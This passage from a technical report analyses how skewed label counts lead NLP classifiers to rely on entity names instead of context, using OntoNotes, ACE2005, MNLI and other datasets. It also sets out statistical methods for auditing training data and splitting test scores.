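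$$\log\frac{13}{2} = \log\frac{1510}{12900} + \log\frac{13/1510}{2/12900}$$

$$1.87 \approx -2.15 + 4.02$$

The label skew is negative because organisations are about 8.5 times as common as locations, partly because OntoNotes defines locations so narrowly. That alone would make "Gardens" more likely to be an organisation, but the name's share of the locations is about 55 times its share of the organisations, which more than offsets the skew. If a classifier wrongly labels "Gardens" a location, the long tail that Nan and colleagues blame cannot be the reason, because organisation is the more common label and the imbalance makes this error less likely.

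The result does not depend on the exact totals. *Information Extraction in Domain and Generic Documents* (2023) gives separate counts for one of four parts of the OntoNotes training data, with 1,941 organisations and 330 locations. If the count for "Gardens" includes its use inside longer names, the better comparison is the number of words in all the names, which is 4,537 for organisations and 609 for locations. Organisations are much more common by either measure. There are only two organisation examples, but a third example would only lower the name's factor from 55 to 37. Some of the 13 location examples may also be annotation errors, if the gardens are parks.

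In another example from Nan and colleagues, a model labels "Chinese" a nationality where the reference label is language. In the training set, the word is labeled a nationality (a type that also covers religious and political groups) 568 times and a language 20 times, a ratio of about 28 to 1. The corrections by Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala imply about 300 language labels in total, but they give no figure for nationalities.

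*Information Extraction in Domain and Generic Documents* describes a part of the data that has 1,211 nationalities and 164 languages, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. The full training set is probably more skewed, because the researchers chose this part for its relatively balanced labels. It has more than half of all the languages, but only 15% of the organisations and 22% of the locations. If it has between 15% and 22% of the nationalities, the full training set has roughly 5,500 to 8,000 of them, or 18 to 27 for every language.

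With a ratio of 7.4, label skew accounts for about 60% of the log odds for "Chinese", and the name's own factor is 3.8. With a ratio of 27, label skew accounts for nearly all of the log odds, and the name's own factor is 1.1. So the rarity of the language label explains most of the preference here. "Chinese" is fairly typical of its kind, since nationalities far outnumber languages across the dataset.

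The example is also weak because its sentence concerns "chinese characters", where either nationality or language would be a defensible label. Another 243 occurrences of the word in the training set have no name label. Some of these are probably oversights, since Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala found "Arabic" unlabelled where it meant the language.

**Rumours and fake news.** The same calculation shows what changed for Donald Trump in the Weibo data. In each row of the table, the first figure is the product of the other two, apart from rounding.

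| Name and labels compared | Odds for the name | Ratio of label totals | Factor for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gardens", location to organisation | 6.5 | 0.12 | 55 |
| "Chinese", nationality to language | 28 | 7.4 to 27 | 3.8 to 1.1 |
| "Donald Trump" 2010–2017, fake to real | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| "Donald Trump" 2018, fake to real | 2.0 | 0.26 | 7.8 |

The ratio of fake to real items fell slightly between the two periods, which alone would have made items about Trump a little less likely to be fake. But the factor for the name clearly rose, by about seventyfold. The size of the rise is uncertain because the earlier figure is based on a single fake item.

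Twitter15 has almost no label skew, with 372 true rumours and 370 false ones. The link between "paul walker" and "True" therefore comes entirely from the name's factor, and balancing the labels further could not weaken it.

Balancing would increase the imbalance for "Gardens". Giving locations and organisations equal total weight in training, a common remedy for rare labels, removes the first term and leaves the second. The weighted counts for "Gardens" would then favour location by 55 to 1, up from 6.5 to 1, while those for "Chinese" would favour nationality by no more than 3.8 to 1, down from 28 to 1.

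## How training turns skewed counts into reliance on names

Skewed counts alone do not force a model into error. A model could learn to label "Gardens" a location when the sentence gives no other clue, and an organisation when the sentence is clearly about a company. It would then match the training counts and still meet the working criterion. Real models often fail to do this because of how they learn.

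### A name and a context cue in a logistic model

The example here, including its numbers, is original to this report. A name occurs in 100 training sentences, 90 times with label A and ten times with label B. For each label, half of the sentences have a context that shows which label is right, and the other half give no clue. A logistic model, which is the two-label version of the softmax layer, gives the probability of A as

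$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u + vc)}}$$

Here $u$ is the weight of the name and $v$ is the weight of the context. The cue $c$ is 1 if the context shows A, −1 if it shows B, and 0 if it shows neither.

In sentences without a clue, only $u$ affects the prediction. The best fit for these sentences is a probability of 0.9 for A, which makes $u$ ln 9, or about 2.2. In the other sentences, the clue is always right, so a larger $v$ always improves the fit. Once $v$ exceeds $u$, the model predicts B whenever the clue indicates B. A skew of 99 to 1 would raise $u$ from 2.2 to 4.6, but $v$ would still exceed it eventually.

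In a model with many names, $u$ would be the sum of two parts, one for how common the labels are and one for the name itself, as in the two-term identity. The context has to outweigh that sum.

Training reaches these weights gradually. Gradient descent, the standard method, starts with weights near zero and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how improbable the correct labels are under the model. Each sentence affects the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. At the start, the model gives A a probability of 0.5 for every sentence, so the error is the same size on every sentence. The 90 sentences labelled A raise $u$ and the ten labelled B lower it, so its first step is 0.5 × (90 − 10)/100 = 0.40. All 50 sentences with a clue raise $v$, but the other 50 do not affect it, so its first step is only 0.25.

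With a step size of 1 and all 100 sentences in every step, $v$ overtakes $u$ after about 24 steps. Until then the model predicts A every time, even for the five sentences whose context clearly shows B. Afterwards it gets those five right and misclassifies only the five B sentences whose context gives no clue.

### The pull of the majority

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a similar model in which the true cue appears in every example and always matches the label. A misleading feature matches the label in a share $p$ of the training examples. The first training step changes this feature's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 for a 90 to 10 split (the logistic loss halves it to the 0.40 above).

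With unlimited training, the model would stop using the misleading feature. But each example's gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so later steps are slow to undo the early ones. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the feature's influence, relative to the true cue's, can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the relative influence, which also increases with $p$.

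To test the effect of counts alone, researchers made two copies of each image in a dataset, one with the misleading feature matching the label and one with it opposing the label. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, but networks trained with them performed worse than networks trained without them when the feature changed at test time. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs of objects.

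A model's reliance on a feature also depends on how easily it can read that feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model in which the strength of the misleading feature, multiplied by the same kind of imbalance factor, competes with the strength of the true one. A name is probably a strong feature in this sense, because the network can read it directly from its token but has to combine several words to get the meaning of the context.

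However, the majority pulls harder only early in training. In the logistic example, the 45 A sentences that contain a clue together pull $v$ nine times as hard at first as the five B sentences that contain one. By the 24th step, the model fits most of the A sentences well, and the five B sentences pull about twice as hard as the 45 A sentences.

This reversal can even make skew useful. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The models could take a shortcut by checking only the largest number. None of 30 two-layer models learned to label every counterexample correctly when the shortcut was right in 50% of the training examples, but 23 of 30 did when it was right in 90%. Chou and Hoang suggest that the models fitted the shortcut examples so quickly that the counterexamples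 came to dominate the gradient.

One-layer models with a single attention head showed the opposite effect, falling from ten successes in 30 to none. The two-layer result also depended on conditions that a name like "Gardens" does not meet. The true rule was exact and applied to every example, and the models still had about 1,600 exceptions to learn from at 90% skew, while "Gardens" has two examples as an organisation.

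### Contexts that are varied and rare

Learning from context is easier in the logistic example than it usually is, because one weight covers every clue. In real text, "reported a loss", "hired a director" and "sued a supplier" can all show that a name is a company, and each phrase may be rare. If the clue appears in a tenth of the sentences instead of half, the first step for $v$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05, while the step for the name stays at 0.40. The context then takes about 200 steps to outweigh the name instead of 24.

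The example also uses one weight for evidence of A and evidence of B. If the words that show B had their own weight, only the five B sentences with a clue would train it, and its first step would be 0.025.

Pretraining should reduce this problem, because a model like BERT already represents related phrases in similar ways. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, using ACE2005, which labels entities as well as events. They kept only some of the training sentences, copied them to restore the original amount of data, and filled the copies with other names of the same type. Keeping more than 30% of the sentences improved scores little for persons, organisations, or places with a government. Scores kept improving for facilities, which have far fewer examples. This fits the idea that rare labels have too few contexts, although the model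 may also have failed to learn the less common contexts of the other types.

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) found that pretrained models learn mainly from frequent patterns and largely fail to recognise rare entities.

With very few examples of a label, a model may also be unable to tell which words matter. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all examples. The probability that it is present in all $n$ examples of a rare class, or absent from all of them, is

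$$2^{1-n}$$

This is one half for two examples and 1 in 512 for ten. Most words occur in far fewer than half of all sentences, but there are so many words that some are likely to fit two examples by chance. The training data for "Gardens" therefore provides little evidence about which parts of the two organisation sentences a model should learn from. Other companies' names can supply this evidence if they occur in similar contexts.

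More examples of the common class can also help a classifier learn that a feature is irrelevant, but only up to a point. Hackstein and Bender trained classifiers on tissue images with 100 examples of the rare class, where the hospital that supplied the image was a misleading clue. Adding examples of the common class at first improved accuracy averaged over the combinations of class and hospital, but accuracy fell again at 30 common examples for every rare one. Label rarity can thus increase reliance on an irrelevant feature through a different mechanism from the skew in any one name's label counts.

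### Stopping before the exceptions count

Developers usually stop fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, when accuracy on ordinary held-out examples levels off. That accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model has learned to use the context. The logistic model is 90% accurate after its first step and can gain only five more points, all from sentences where the context contradicts the name. The problem is made worse by a trade-off proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which is that relying on a misleading feature can lower the loss on new data from the same source.

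In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) followed this process in BERT. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. When the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, one usually follows from the other. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three epochs, or passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words, kept rising until about the tenth. With the longer training, HANS accuracy averaged 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in earlier work and about 50% for guessing.

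The training data contained only 727 pairs in which the second sentence used no new words but did not follow from the first. The loss on pairs of this kind took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. If training had stopped at the third epoch, the model would have missed much of what it could learn from them.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, also report that BERT learns shortcuts early, within the first epoch. They rank the words for each label by local mutual information:

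$$LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) \cdot \log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

This measure multiplies how often the word and label occur together by how much the word raises the label's probability. The resulting ranking has a long tail, and Du and colleagues argue that models rely on the highest-ranked words. In 25.3% of the MNLI training examples, the word that most influenced BERT's prediction ranked in the top 5%. But these words are mostly function words and punctuation, which are common in any text, and Du and colleagues give no baseline for how often one of them would be the most influential word by chance.

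Their evidence on timing is also partly circular. They identify shortcut examples in part by checking whether the model's reasons for its prediction are similar after the first epoch and at the end of training, so these examples are bound to look as if the model learned them early. Tu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they define the exceptions only by the words and labels in the examples.

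### Memorising the exceptions

Longer training helps only if the model learns what the exceptions have in common. A large network can also fit each exception separately, using incidental details such as a date or an unusual word. The exception then produces little loss, so training on it barely changes how much weight the model gives the context.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use a simple linear model to show how memorization can keep a model reliant on a misleading feature. The feature matches the label in 90% of the training examples and is easier to learn than the true feature. When the examples have no details unique to them, the model first follows the misleading feature, then shifts to the true one and labels new exceptions correctly. When each example also has random details, the model uses them to fit the exceptions and never makes the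 shift. It gets every training example right but labels new ones by the misleading feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough random detail, this can happen even if the misleading feature matches the label in only slightly more than half of the examples.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain why training would settle on this solution. When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards a set with small weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. A model that uses the misleading feature has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses a noisy true feature has to memorise every example where noise makes that feature point to the wrong label. If exceptions are few and the misleading feature is less noisy than the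 true one, a model can fit the data with smaller weights by relying on the misleading feature.

In the logistic example, a classifier that used only the name would have to memorise ten sentences, one that used only the context would have to memorise 50, and one that used both would have to memorise five. Adding the context to the name therefore leaves five fewer sentences to memorise. This is worthwhile only if learning the context is easier than memorising those five sentences, which is less likely when they contain five different clues.

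Nagarajan and colleagues found that this can happen even when the true feature is not noisy. In their image data, a classifier needed larger weights to separate many examples than a few, so it could keep its weights smaller by using the misleading feature for the majority and the true one only for the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size by classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. As they widened the network, its average error fell, but its error on the worst-affected group rose from 25.6% to over 60%, even though they gave the rare groups extra weight in training. In artificial data, larger models no longer did worse once examples that broke the correlation were as common as the rest.

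Tests of pretrained language models found the opposite. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, the larger version of BERT scored 71.4% on HANS, nine points more than the smaller one, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. These models must have learned something general from the exceptions, since memorising them would not help with new sentence pairs. When Tu and colleagues removed enough of the exceptions, most of the models fell to near chance. Larger models and longer training brought much smaller gains on a harder test, with question pairs that use the same words in a different order. So pretraining makes it easier to learn from a few hundred exceptions if they share a simple pattern, but if a name has only two exceptions, they may not share one.

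Entity recognisers memorise individual labels. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that they fit real labelling errors almost immediately, but simulated errors only later in training. This is probably because real errors follow patterns, such as annotators' habits, which a model can learn more easily than random mistakes.

### Retraining on random names

All of this suggests that training does less to make a model use context when a name reliably predicts its label. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this idea by changing the names in ACE2005 and retraining the model each time to see how the names affect learning, which tests of finished models cannot show. They used the larger version of BERT with an added layer that scores whole sequences of labels. In the original data, 58.4% of the test mentions also occur in the training set.

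The experiment had three conditions. The first kept the original data. The second replaced every occurrence of a name with the same random string of words, so "Putin" became "the united" throughout. This removed name regularity, such as the pattern of first name plus surname, but kept mention coverage. The third gave every mention its own string, so one "Putin" became "the united" and another became "which girl". A model then had almost no useful information except the context.

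| Micro F1 | Original names | One string per name | One string per mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 81.76 | 62.28 | 51.58 |
| Persons | 86.31 | 73.41 | 61.78 |
| Organisations | 76.49 | 44.34 | 39.40 |
| Places with a government | 80.89 | 49.71 | 33.27 |
| Weapons | 74.70 | 33.33 | 9.38 |

Overall, F1 fell by 24% in the second condition and 37% in the third. Lin and colleagues then separated the mentions that occur in the training data from those that do not:

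| Mentions | Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Original names | 83.37 | 89.08 |
| In the training data | One string per name | 82.47 | 76.31 |
| Not in the training data | Original names | 72.97 | 79.11 |
| Not in the training data | One string per name | 38.29 | 46.72 |
| Not in the training data | One string per mention | 49.40 | 54.01 |

When each name was consistently replaced with one meaningless string, precision on familiar strings hardly fell, because the model had learned which strings go with which labels. On unfamiliar strings, it did worse than the model trained without repeated strings. Lin and colleagues conclude that high mention coverage leads models to memorise common names and neglect the context.

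The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of unfamiliar mentions differ. With one string per name, only about 42% of the test mentions are unfamiliar. With one string per mention, nearly all of them are, and their F1 works out to 51.6, the same as for the whole test set. ACE2005 also labels pronouns and descriptions, such as "he" and "the president". Common ones occur in the training data, so they would count as familiar with one string per name but unfamiliar with one string per mention. If their contexts are easier, the model trained with one string per mention would score higher on unfamiliar mentions even if both models had learned equally well from context.

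Differences in the mix of entity types cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears within types. For places with a government, precision on unfamiliar mentions rose from 18.60 to 32.92. For facilities, it barely changed, from 27.40 to 27.74. The mix of names, pronouns and descriptions could still differ within each type. A fairer test would score both models on the same set of mentions, those whose original names are missing from the training data.

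The random strings also change more than how familiar the names are. Many are ordinary words that make a sentence ungrammatical, so a pretrained model may have trouble detecting where the mention begins and ends. Some suggest an entity type themselves, as when "Blair" becomes "Hillsborough", a place name. Both kinds of replacement remove legitimate evidence, such as a typical first name. The drops in F1 are therefore a poor measure of how often the original model misuses names.

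Lin and colleagues also did not vary the balance of labels for each name. The strings in the second condition kept the labels of the names they replaced, whether or not those labels were skewed. The experiment supports the claim that repetition can weaken the learning of context, but it does not show how much a 90 to 10 label split adds to that effect.

### Where a name acts inside a classifier

The film review experiment in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* controlled both the frequency of a name and its balance of labels. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on about 25,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. They linked one actor to positive reviews and another to negative ones. When each name appeared in 72 reviews, replacing the original actor with the one linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. Accuracy on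 negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the actor linked to positive reviews replaced the original.

Rarer names had less predictable effects. With 24 reviews per actor, two of the four models lost about 15 points on negative reviews that named the "positive" actor, and the other two lost less than one. When only 80% of each actor's 24 reviews had the linked label, the average loss was four points. "Gardens" has a similar label balance but fewer examples, and unlike an actor's name in a review, it is some evidence for its usual label.

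To find where the name affected the model, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on a review with the linked actor's name and on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender. They copied one component's internal values from the second run into the first and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed. If the copied values changed the prediction, that component must have carried information about the name.

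Two parts of the network mattered most. The feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each token's vector separately, seems to add information about the actor. A few attention heads in the last two of the 12 layers carried this information from the name's position to the final token, where GPT-2 produces the label. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that mix information from different tokens. One head in the last layer had the largest effect.

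Eshuijs and colleagues then ran the model on reviews with a random name, but replaced the values along this route alone with those from the linked actor's name. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so part of the effect must come through other routes. Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss from about 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original actors changed by less than one point.

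In models trained with fewer reviews per actor, the effect was spread over more components. When actors appeared least often, the most important head hardly distinguished the linked actor from a random name. An auditor looking for a few responsible heads is therefore more likely to find them for common names than for names as rare as "Gardens".

The route from name to label may also be shorter in an entity recogniser based on BERT. GPT-2 has to move information from the name to the end of the text before it can give a label, but BERT's output layer uses the vector at the name's own position. That vector can keep information about the name from the first layer to the last without an attention head moving it from another position.

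## Checking the training data and splitting the test scores

An auditor can learn a lot from existing data before tracing a name through a network or writing new test sentences. Label counts in the training set show which names have skewed labels, and ordinary test scores can be split to show how the model handles those names. The calculations in this section are original to this report unless a source is cited.

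### Counting the labels of each name

The first step is to make a table with a row for each name and a column for each label. The table should also include counts of how often the name occurs without a label or inside a longer name. For "Chinese", a table with columns only for nationality and language would leave out almost a third of the occurrences that Nan and colleagues count, since 243 have no label and 42 are inside the names of organisations.

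*Event Detection Explorer* (Zhang, Ingale and colleagues, 2022) includes such a table for the triggers in MAVEN's training set. Of the 7,074 words that trigger at least one event, 66% trigger only one event type. Many of these words are too rare to show a second type, since only 963 of the 7,074 have 20 or more examples. But even among the 963, 61% have one type that far outnumbers the others.

The table also makes labelling mistakes quick to find. "Storm" is labelled as a catastrophe in 925 examples and as one of five other types in 22, including 14 as an attack. Zhang and colleagues read the examples with unusual labels and found that many were mislabelled. They then checked about 10,000 examples across all the event types and considered roughly a quarter of them debatable.

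### Pointwise mutual information and the z-statistic

Counts alone do not show whether a name is unusual, because some labels are common for every name. Two standard statistics compare a name's labels with the dataset as a whole. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the label's share among the name's examples, divided by its share among all names:

$$PMI(e, a) = \ln\frac{P(a \mid e)}{P(a)}$$

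The z-statistic measures the same difference in units of the variation expected by chance. If a name has $n$ examples, a share $\hat{p}$ of them has the label, and the label's base rate is $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Gardner and colleagues use an even split over all labels in place of the base rate, which tests for uniformity instead of independence.

The totals worked out earlier for OntoNotes give base rates of 1.8% for locations and 15.8% for organisations. The first two rows of the table use the real counts, and the other two are hypothetical.

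| Name and label | Examples | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gardens" as a location | 13 of 15 | 3.85 | 24.4 |
| "Gardens" as an organisation | 2 of 15 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| "Gardens" as an organisation, with one label changed | 3 of 15 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| A name seen once, as a location | 1 of 1 | 3.99 | 7.3 |

The two real PMI values differ by 4.02, the name's own term in the earlier breakdown of its log odds. PMI therefore removes the label skew, but this can hide what a model learns. "Chinese" has a PMI of about 2.2 for language and between 2.3 and 2.7 for nationality, depending on how many nationalities the dataset contains. The word looks almost equally associated with both labels, although it has 28 nationality examples for every language example. A classifier trained on unweighted data learns from the full odds, so an auditor also needs the raw counts.

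The last row shows that both statistics are unreliable for rare names. A single example gives a higher PMI than the 13 examples for "Gardens", and its z of 7.3 would normally count as overwhelming evidence. Yet 1.8% of all names are locations, so a name with one example has a 1.8% chance of getting this score by luck. The z-statistic assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve. This is roughly true only when the expected count is at least about five, and the expected number of locations among 15 names is 0.28. The problem is worst for rare labels, which matter most in a long-tailed dataset.

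An exact binomial test, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gives a p-value of 1.8% for the name seen once and far less than one in a billion for "Gardens". The link between "Gardens" and location is therefore real if the 15 examples are independent. They may not be, since one article about a park can supply several of them.

The strength of the link is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of locations runs from 62% to 96%, or odds between 1.6 to 1 and 26 to 1. For organisations, even the direction is unclear, because changing one label turns the PMI from negative to positive. The statistics are useful for deciding which names to examine first, but the values are rough for any name with a few dozen examples or fewer.

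### Mention coverage and label consistency

A skewed name can only affect the test score if it occurs in the test set. Mention coverage is the share of the $N$ test mentions whose name $n_i$ also occurs in the set of training names $T$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[n_i \in T]$$

*TMR* (Tu and Lignos, 2021) reports a coverage of 54% for ReCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, and 71% for OntoNotes, counting only exact, case-sensitive matches of the whole name. Coverage differs widely between labels. In ReCoNLL, 82% of the test locations occur in the training data, but only 15% of the persons do. A model could therefore get most locations right by memorizing them, but it has to label most persons in some other way.

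Coverage ignores whether a name had the same label in training. Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, add this with a measure they call label consistency. For a test mention with name $n$ and correct label $y$, it is

$$c(n, y) = \frac{\text{training examples of } n \text{ with label } y}{\text{training examples of } n}$$

"Gardens" scores 0.87 in a test sentence where it is a location and 0.13 where it is an organisation. The paper's formula divides by the size of the whole training set, but its "New York" example divides by the number of times the name occurs, which is the version that makes sense.

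The result also depends on whether the denominator includes unlabelled occurrences. "Storm" has a consistency of 0.98 as a catastrophe when only labelled examples count, but 0.54 when the denominator also includes the 771 occurrences with no event label. The first figure is suited to studying whether a model confuses event types, and the second is suited to studying whether it detects events at all.

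Fu, Liu and Neubig trained 12 models on six datasets, grouped the test names by consistency and several other properties, and compared the groups' F1 scores. Consistency correlated strongly with F1 on every dataset, while the effect of individual word frequency varied widely, and they conclude that consistency is a decisive factor. But for most models, F1 correlated even more strongly with how often the whole name occurs, so the results do not separate the effect of consistent labels from that of repetition.

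The lowest group also seems to combine names that never occur in the training data with names that occur only under other labels, since neither kind has matching examples. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect whether a name occurs in the training data at all. An audit needs to separate the two kinds because the training data gives the model no label for the first and a misleading one for the second.

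In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave a BERT model several consecutive sentences instead of one. Its F1 on weblogs rose from 66.4 to 76.4, and across datasets the names with low consistency gained most. Some of the earlier errors on these names probably occurred because a single sentence did not contain enough information. Those errors would not count as caused by the name under the working criterion.

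Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, define a related measure, the entity coverage ratio, which averages consistency over all test mentions of a name. Their example is "chelsea", with six training examples as a person and four as an organisation, and three and two in the test set:

$$\rho = \frac{0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2}{5} = 0.52$$

(The paper gives a divisor of 3, but only 5 produces its stated result.) This average is useful for comparing datasets, but it combines mentions that match a name's usual label with mentions that don't. To find misused names, an auditor should keep a separate value for each mention.

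### Splitting scores by label frequency

The most common way to break down a test score is by the number of training examples per label. Nan and colleagues begin their paper with such a comparison. They report a macro F1 of 71.6 for labels with many examples and 41.7 for labels with few, and attribute the figures to an existing model for named entity recognition. The same two numbers appear in their event detection results on ACE2005. The model, Dep-Guided LSTM, does come from research on entity recognition, but its scores on that task are different:

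| Task and dataset | Many examples | Few examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection, ACE2005 | 71.6 | 41.7 | 29.9 |
| Entity recognition, OntoNotes 5.0 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 15.0 |
| Entity recognition, ATIS (flight enquiries) | 92.9 | 65.4 | 27.5 |

The quoted gap is twice the gap on OntoNotes, the dataset that "Gardens" comes from. Rare labels still do worse in all three rows, but the scores do not show why.

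Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *LEVEN*, provide a more detailed breakdown. Their dataset contains 8,116 Chinese criminal case documents with 108 event types. The best model, a version of BERT, had a micro F1 of 85.5 overall but only 66.0 on types with fewer than 50 examples. The scores of individual types vary much more than this comparison suggests:

| Examples of the type | Types | F1 below 60 | F1 of 60 to 80 | F1 of 80 or more |
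|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 150 to 500 | 28 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| More than 500 | 59 | 0 | 14 | 45 |

Rarity clearly matters, since all nine of the worst types are rare. But eight of the 21 rare types score at least 80, so rarity alone does not cause failure. The suicide type has only 55 examples and an F1 of 95.65, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of words for it. That score is also uncertain. It equals 22/23, which fits 11 correct answers and one error, and a second error would have lowered it by four or five points.

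A common label can also score poorly. *En-ViMedNER* (2026), an English-Vietnamese collection of biomedical text, lists scores for its five most common and five rarest labels. The lowest score is 31.8, for the common label "finding", which has 3,108 mentions. Two of the rarest labels, "body substance" and "virus", score 61.2 and 59.1, well above the average of 49.0 for all labels. The paper suggests that some labels are hard to tell apart because their meanings overlap. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset on prion diseases, points instead to varied wording, since even common labels such as "symptom" cover hundreds of different expressions. A rare label's score can also mean little. In *PrionNER*, "prevalence" has four training mentions and one test mention, so its recall can only be 0 or 100.

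A frequency split also counts errors that don't involve choosing between labels. In LEVEN, 83% of the model's errors were either missed events or ordinary words labelled as events, so at most 17% were real events given the wrong type. In a sample of cases, an annotator judged that correcting about 37% of the errors would require better use of context. For example, "call" has one label if the person is calling the police and another if they are calling anyone else. The label's frequency does not show which errors are of this kind.

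### Splitting scores by whether the name is familiar

A second common split separates names that occur in the training data from names that do not. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) used this split for systems older than BERT, and Lin and colleagues used it in their experiment with random names. For BERT on ReCoNLL, Tu and Lignos report 88.0% recall on names absent from the training data. Their other figures imply about 96% recall on names that occur there with the correct label.

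This gap measures how much familiarity helps, but not whether the model relies on it too much. A model that relies entirely on names will do well on familiar ones, because most of them have their usual label, and badly on new ones, because it has learned no label for them. A model that uses names only when the sentence gives no other clue can show the same gap, because familiar names whose test label differs from their training label are too rare to change the average much.

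### Splitting scores by the name's usual label

An auditor needs to split the test mentions of familiar names by whether the correct label is the one the name had most often in training. Let $m(n)$ be the most frequent training label of the name $n$. A test mention of $n$ with correct label $y$ is a majority mention if $y = m(n)$ and a minority mention if $y \neq m(n)$. Names with a tie for the most frequent label need their own group.

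A name's usual label differs from the correct label only in minority mentions, so a model that follows the name gets majority mentions right and minority mentions wrong. The other two splits put both kinds of mention in the same group, where the correct answers outnumber the errors.

The correct label must also stay fixed, because a name's less common label is often a rare label in the dataset as a whole. Models A and B from the first section show why, if the 45 organisations that Model B labelled correctly have names that are usually organisations:

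| Correct answers | Organisation names with their usual label | Organisation names that are usually locations |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: never answers "organisation" | 0 of 45 | 0 of 5 |
| Model B: follows the name's usual label | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 |

The five minority mentions alone would not be enough to distinguish the models. Model A's results on the other 45 organisations show that it has a general problem with the label.

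It also helps to count how often the model gives a minority mention the name's usual label, because a model can fail in other ways. In *Padārtha*, the Sanskrit test described earlier, the models gave the wrong label to at most 33% of minority mentions and the right label to at most 33%. At least a third of the mentions fell into neither group, presumably because the models missed the name or got its boundaries wrong. Those failures are not evidence that the models relied on the name to choose a label.

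Fu and colleagues use a split close to this one on CoNLL-2003. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and a model that uses Flair, a network that reads text character by character.

| Training labels of the name | BERT | Flair |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct label | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Correct label in more than half of the examples | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Correct label in half of the examples or fewer | 86.7 | 87.1 |
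| Never the correct label | 77.8 | 73.6 |
| Name not in the training data | 92.4 | 93.4 |

Both models did much worse on names they had seen only with other labels than on names they had never seen. The most likely explanation is that the models favored the label they had usually seen with a name, since a lack of information would have hurt them more on new names. On Twitter posts, where all the scores were much lower, the difference was smaller and did not appear for every model.

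Labelling mistakes exaggerate the effect on CoNLL-2003. A test name with the wrong reference label often seems to contradict its training examples, so these mistakes are concentrated in the low-consistency groups. Fu and colleagues used those groups to find mistakes and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences. This raised BERT's overall F1 by only 0.8 points, but 65 sentences is large compared with the small number of mentions in the lowest group.

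Tu and Lignos used the corrected data and measured recall, because a false positive has no correct label to place it in one of the groups. BERT found 85.3% of the names it had seen only with other labels, compared with 88.0% of new names. For Flair, the figures were 78.5% and 90.3%. BERT's gap is under three points, compared with almost 15 in the earlier table, although the models and metrics also differ.

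Even these gaps are between groups with different mixes of labels. More than half of the new names in ReCoNLL are persons, while over 80% of the names seen only with other labels are organisations, mostly sports teams named after cities. A fair comparison would use only organisations, but the published figures do not allow it.

### How few examples remain

ReCoNLL has 5,648 test mentions, and only 85 of them (1.5%) have names that appear in the training data only under other labels. The gap of almost seven points between BERT and Flair on these amounts to about six mentions. If the true recall is around 80%, a sample of 85 has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 250 mentions.

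OntoNotes has twice as many test mentions, but only about 100 of them (0.9%) are of this kind, which Tu and Lignos considered too few to report scores on. Both totals would be higher if they included minority mentions, such as "Gardens" as an organisation, where the correct label does occur in training but is less common.

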